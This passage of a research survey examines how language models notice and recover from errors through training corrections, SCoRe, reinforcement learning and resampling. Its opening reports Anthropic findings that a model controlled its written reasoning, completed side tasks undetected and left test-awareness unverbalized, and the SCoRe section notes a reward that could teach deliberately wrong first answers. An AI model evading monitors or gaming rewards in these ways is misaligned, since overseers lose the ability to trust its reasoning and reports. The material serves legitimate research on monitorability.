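Anthropic's recent documents treat written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". An earlier card, for Mythos 5, reports that the model's reasoning about being graded was "not always verbalized" and that its reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than previous models'.

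Anthropic reads internal states as well as text. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's tests of the newer Mythos 5.2 linked a concrete choice to internal signs that the model thought it was being tested in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic does not show how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated monitoring of internal use alongside isolated test environments, code reviews and systems that block actions, so its safety case does not depend on monitoring alone.

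People outside the developer often see less of a model's reasoning. Many products show users only a summary, which may leave out a correction the model wrote or hide a contradiction, so users can't tell whether the model acknowledged a recovery in its original reasoning. By contrast, when METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 before release, Anthropic provided access "with visible reasoning" for ten business days.

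Korbak and colleagues also warn that if users are shown all of a model's reasoning, developers might feel pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it all.

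## Changes to training and sampling that improve recovery

An explanation of why models fail to recover is more credible if a change based on it makes them recover more often. Researchers have tried adding corrections to training data, rewarding models for improving their own answers, and using sampling methods that abandon a bad start. Some of these changes help a model notice, locate or repair an error, while others only help it avoid one.

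### Corrections in the training data

After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example replies. Tsui suspected that models overlook errors in their own replies because these examples rarely contain corrections. People who write the examples tend to submit a polished version. Tsui counted words and phrases such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in several fine-tuning sets. The median count per example was zero in each of five ordinary sets, and 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models.

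Part of this difference is due to length, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies. Another dataset, built for training a reasoning model, also had a median of zero. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence. Tsui tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

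The model tended to miss errors in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning reduced this blind spot by 76% on average. On the harder mathematics problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 2.0% to 23.2%. More than 98% of the fine-tuning traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so this improvement probably did not come only from learning more mathematics.

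The training seems mainly to have helped the model notice its errors, since it could already repair some of them when they appeared in a user's message. The training also required few resources. However, Tsui's benchmark can't measure whether the model also began to abandon right answers.

Tsui also altered models' internal states directly. The states at the end of an error differ depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting them towards the states for errors in user messages made two models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size mostly had no effect. Adding "Wait" also produced many corrections but barely moved the states in that direction, so there seems to be more than one way to get a model to check what it has written.

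### Pretraining on corrected mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether corrections help more if a model sees them during pretraining. They trained models from scratch on program-generated word problems, so they knew exactly which steps were wrong. Each solution calculated one quantity at a time, using very easy arithmetic. The most common mistake was starting on a quantity too early, such as trying to calculate the number of bags for the baker's rolls before knowing how many rolls were left.

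The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions, following each with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models trained with more mistakes trained on fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on problems that took 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in the training problems.

| Chance of inserting a mistake at each step | Accuracy |
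|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 93.6% |

Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they did not learn to make mistakes constantly. Going back that often could be enough to explain the 14-point gain, but the training may also have made the models less likely to make mistakes.

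Teaching a model to correct its errors was much harder after pretraining than during it. When Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on error-free solutions and then used LoRA to train it on corrections, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all its parameters on enough corrections did improve accuracy, but took as much compute as pretraining on them.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's success with LoRA. A likely reason is that Ye's models had never seen a correction, whereas Llama had probably seen many in its pretraining text. A small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to bring out a skill a model already has, but not to teach it a new one.

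Ye and colleagues also made artificial mistakes in a simple way, by inserting a randomly chosen later step too early. This worked nearly as well as their carefully constructed mistakes. Wu and colleagues had much less success in getting models trained on artificial mistakes to correct their own. Ye's artificial mistakes closely resembled the models' own, which is harder to achieve for ordinary reasoning.

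### Rewarding a better second attempt

Another option is to train a model on its own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, attempt competition mathematics problems, review each answer and try again. They then fine-tuned it on selected pairs of attempts. This produced little self-correction, so they developed a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The last two columns of the table are percentages of all problems.

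| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections and pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers matched with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Simple fine-tuning failed for two reasons. First, training changed the mistakes the model made, so it got better at correcting a fixed collection of old attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model learned to make few or no changes on its second attempt.

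Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model on its current attempts, which avoids training it on mistakes it no longer makes. But the resulting model still seldom changed its answer. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer as by correcting a wrong one.

SCoRe makes that shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. Training rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by improving the second attempt.
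2. Training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second for any improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right answer, 0 for staying wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. If the first attempt's reward is included, the total is 3 for going from wrong to right but only 2 for being right twice. Training with this formula could therefore teach a model to answer wrongly at first. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first attempts became more accurate.

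In mathematics, review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Repair improved more on programming problems, where the researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro and the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Leaving out the first stage of the method cut the 4.4-point gain in mathematics to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6.

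SCoRe needs problems with checkable answers, and a second attempt takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. That computation may be worthwhile, because voting among 32 separate attempts per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while correcting each of 16 attempts once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points with the same total number of solutions.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses second attempts to train better first attempts. The model makes an attempt, receives feedback from its environment, writes a reflection and tries again. Training then teaches it to produce the successful second attempt directly from the original question. The method improves learning efficiency and final performance, but its last step makes bad starts less likely without training the model to recover from them.

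### Whether reinforcement learning creates backtracking

SCoRe explicitly rewards correction, but models can also start to backtrack when training rewards only the final result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward for correct answers in the required format. Training then made answers more or less likely according to how their reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

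$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces became longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and presents reflection as something that emerged from the training. In DeepSeek's example, the model interrupts its algebra to reconsider an equation. It isn't clear that the model was recovering from an error, because the algebra shown before the interruption is correct, though some of the text is omitted.

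Whether reinforcement learning created this behaviour depends on what the model could do beforehand. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. Each version received reasoning with planted errors, followed by "Wait," and continued from there. For example, an early version with 7 billion parameters wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its total. In 231 of 240 combinations of version and test, the model reached at least one correct answer. That is a low standard, but accuracy also tended to rise with the amount of pretraining.

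The models did worse on their own errors. At least one correction appeared in 154 of the 240 combinations. On school arithmetic, models acknowledged their errors more often as pretraining went on (correlation 0.75), but their accuracy improved much less consistently (correlation 0.26). Models may therefore learn to notice errors before they learn to correct them, though these tests used only questions that every saved version of the same size had answered wrongly.

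The study also helps explain what "Wait" does. Let $e$ be the share of continuations in which the model acknowledges an error after "Wait". On one set of arithmetic problems with planted errors, accuracy closely followed

$$\text{accuracy with "Wait"} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy when the added text says "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{silent}}$ is the accuracy without added text when the model doesn't acknowledge an error. If these are 60% and 20% and the model acknowledges an error half the time, its accuracy will be 40%. This suggests that "Wait" works by making the model notice errors more often, not by making it better at repairing them.

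In Tsui's tests, adding "Wait" after a planted error raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For planted errors, at least, much of the benefit of reasoning training may come from making the model check its work without being told to.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested whether a model's earlier habits affect how much it improves with reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B received identical training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked more than Llama.

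The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of backtracking and other useful habits before repeating the reinforcement learning, and it did as well as Qwen. Examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked equally well, while examples that replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%. Llama also caught up after extra pretraining on mathematical text selected for these habits, but not after pretraining on text that mostly lacked them.

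These controls are good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened habits the models already had. They don't rule out that it can create new ones, because a longer run might eventually find and reward a rare behaviour. Countdown also favours backtracking unusually strongly, because failed combinations of numbers are a normal part of the search and the target makes each failure obvious. A wrong subtraction that gives a plausible result is harder to notice.

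*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on artificial traces with different amounts of backtracking, and found that the best amount depended on the task's difficulty. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning is better than imitation for learning to backtrack efficiently. But training does not always make changes of course useful. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's small models, traces with a change of course were generally less accurate than those without one at every stage of reinforcement learning.

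Training on examples of reflection may also help for reasons unrelated to recovery. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six answers, keeping total tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Since the traces were correct even when cut at the first answer, the extra reflection mostly confirmed right answers and gave the models little practice at overturning wrong ones.

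*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that including reflection in training data improves first attempts. Kang and colleagues also found that stopping a model once it had produced a few plausible answers cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

### Starting again

All these training methods leave the wrong text in place. A sampling procedure can discard it instead, so the model only has to avoid making the error again rather than repair it. These procedures differ in how much information about the error they require.

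| Method | Must notice an error? | Must locate it? | Text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | Yes | Usually | None |
| Return to the last good step | Yes | Yes | Everything from the error onward |
| Restart from the question | Yes | No | The whole trace |
| Vote among separate attempts | No | No | None, but every attempt costs a full trace |

Voting is simple but takes a lot of compute. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reduces the compute by abandoning weak starts. The model writes the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts, and a separate model, trained to judge reasoning steps, scores these openings. The first model then finishes only the best 16, and a vote among them decides the answer. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and a science test.

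| Model | 64 full attempts | 16 attempts without selection | Best 16 of 64 starts | Tokens used by the best 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 79.2 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 27% |

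The token percentages are relative to 64 full attempts and include the discarded starts. Selecting the best starts saves about 70% of the tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but most of that saving comes from finishing fewer attempts. Sixteen attempts without selection used 25% of the tokens and lost only about two points of accuracy, so the selection itself is worth roughly one to three points. Each competition had just 30 problems, so differences this small are uncertain.

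The method also needs a second model, which takes time to load. For Qwen3-8B, the procedure took 37% as long as 64 full attempts, although it used only 28% of the tokens. Judging attempts after 256 tokens worked less well than judging them after 512, probably because there was too little reasoning to assess. The method avoids some starts from which recovery would be unlikely, but it doesn't make a model better at recovering.

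Ye and colleagues tested deleting mistakes partway through a solution. They trained a probe to detect when a model had started on a quantity it was not yet ready to calculate. When the probe detected this mistake, the procedure deleted the sentence and the model tried again, with up to 10 retries per solution. On the 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%, compared with about 95% for the best model pretrained on corrections.

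The researchers conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from sampling again. However, their probe was about 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the models' first mistakes. When they replaced it with a perfect detector, the models' accuracy rose much further. Missed errors therefore explain at least part of the poor result, and deletion may work well with a reliable detector. The procedure also uses extra compute to run the detector throughout the solution and generate each new attempt.

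Erasing wrong text makes a model less likely to keep a wrong answer but doesn't ensure a correct one. In Guo's rebus experiments, the models mostly switched to other wrong answers, and restarting from the last valid step corrected only about a fifth of Zhu's failed mathematics traces. Models that can rewrite their own earlier tokens don't need an outside program to erase them, but they still have to identify which tokens to change and replace them with better ones.

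Fresh attempts also help little when a model almost never solves the problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 16 independent attempts will include a right answer only about 28% of the time, and even then voting will usually select a different answer.
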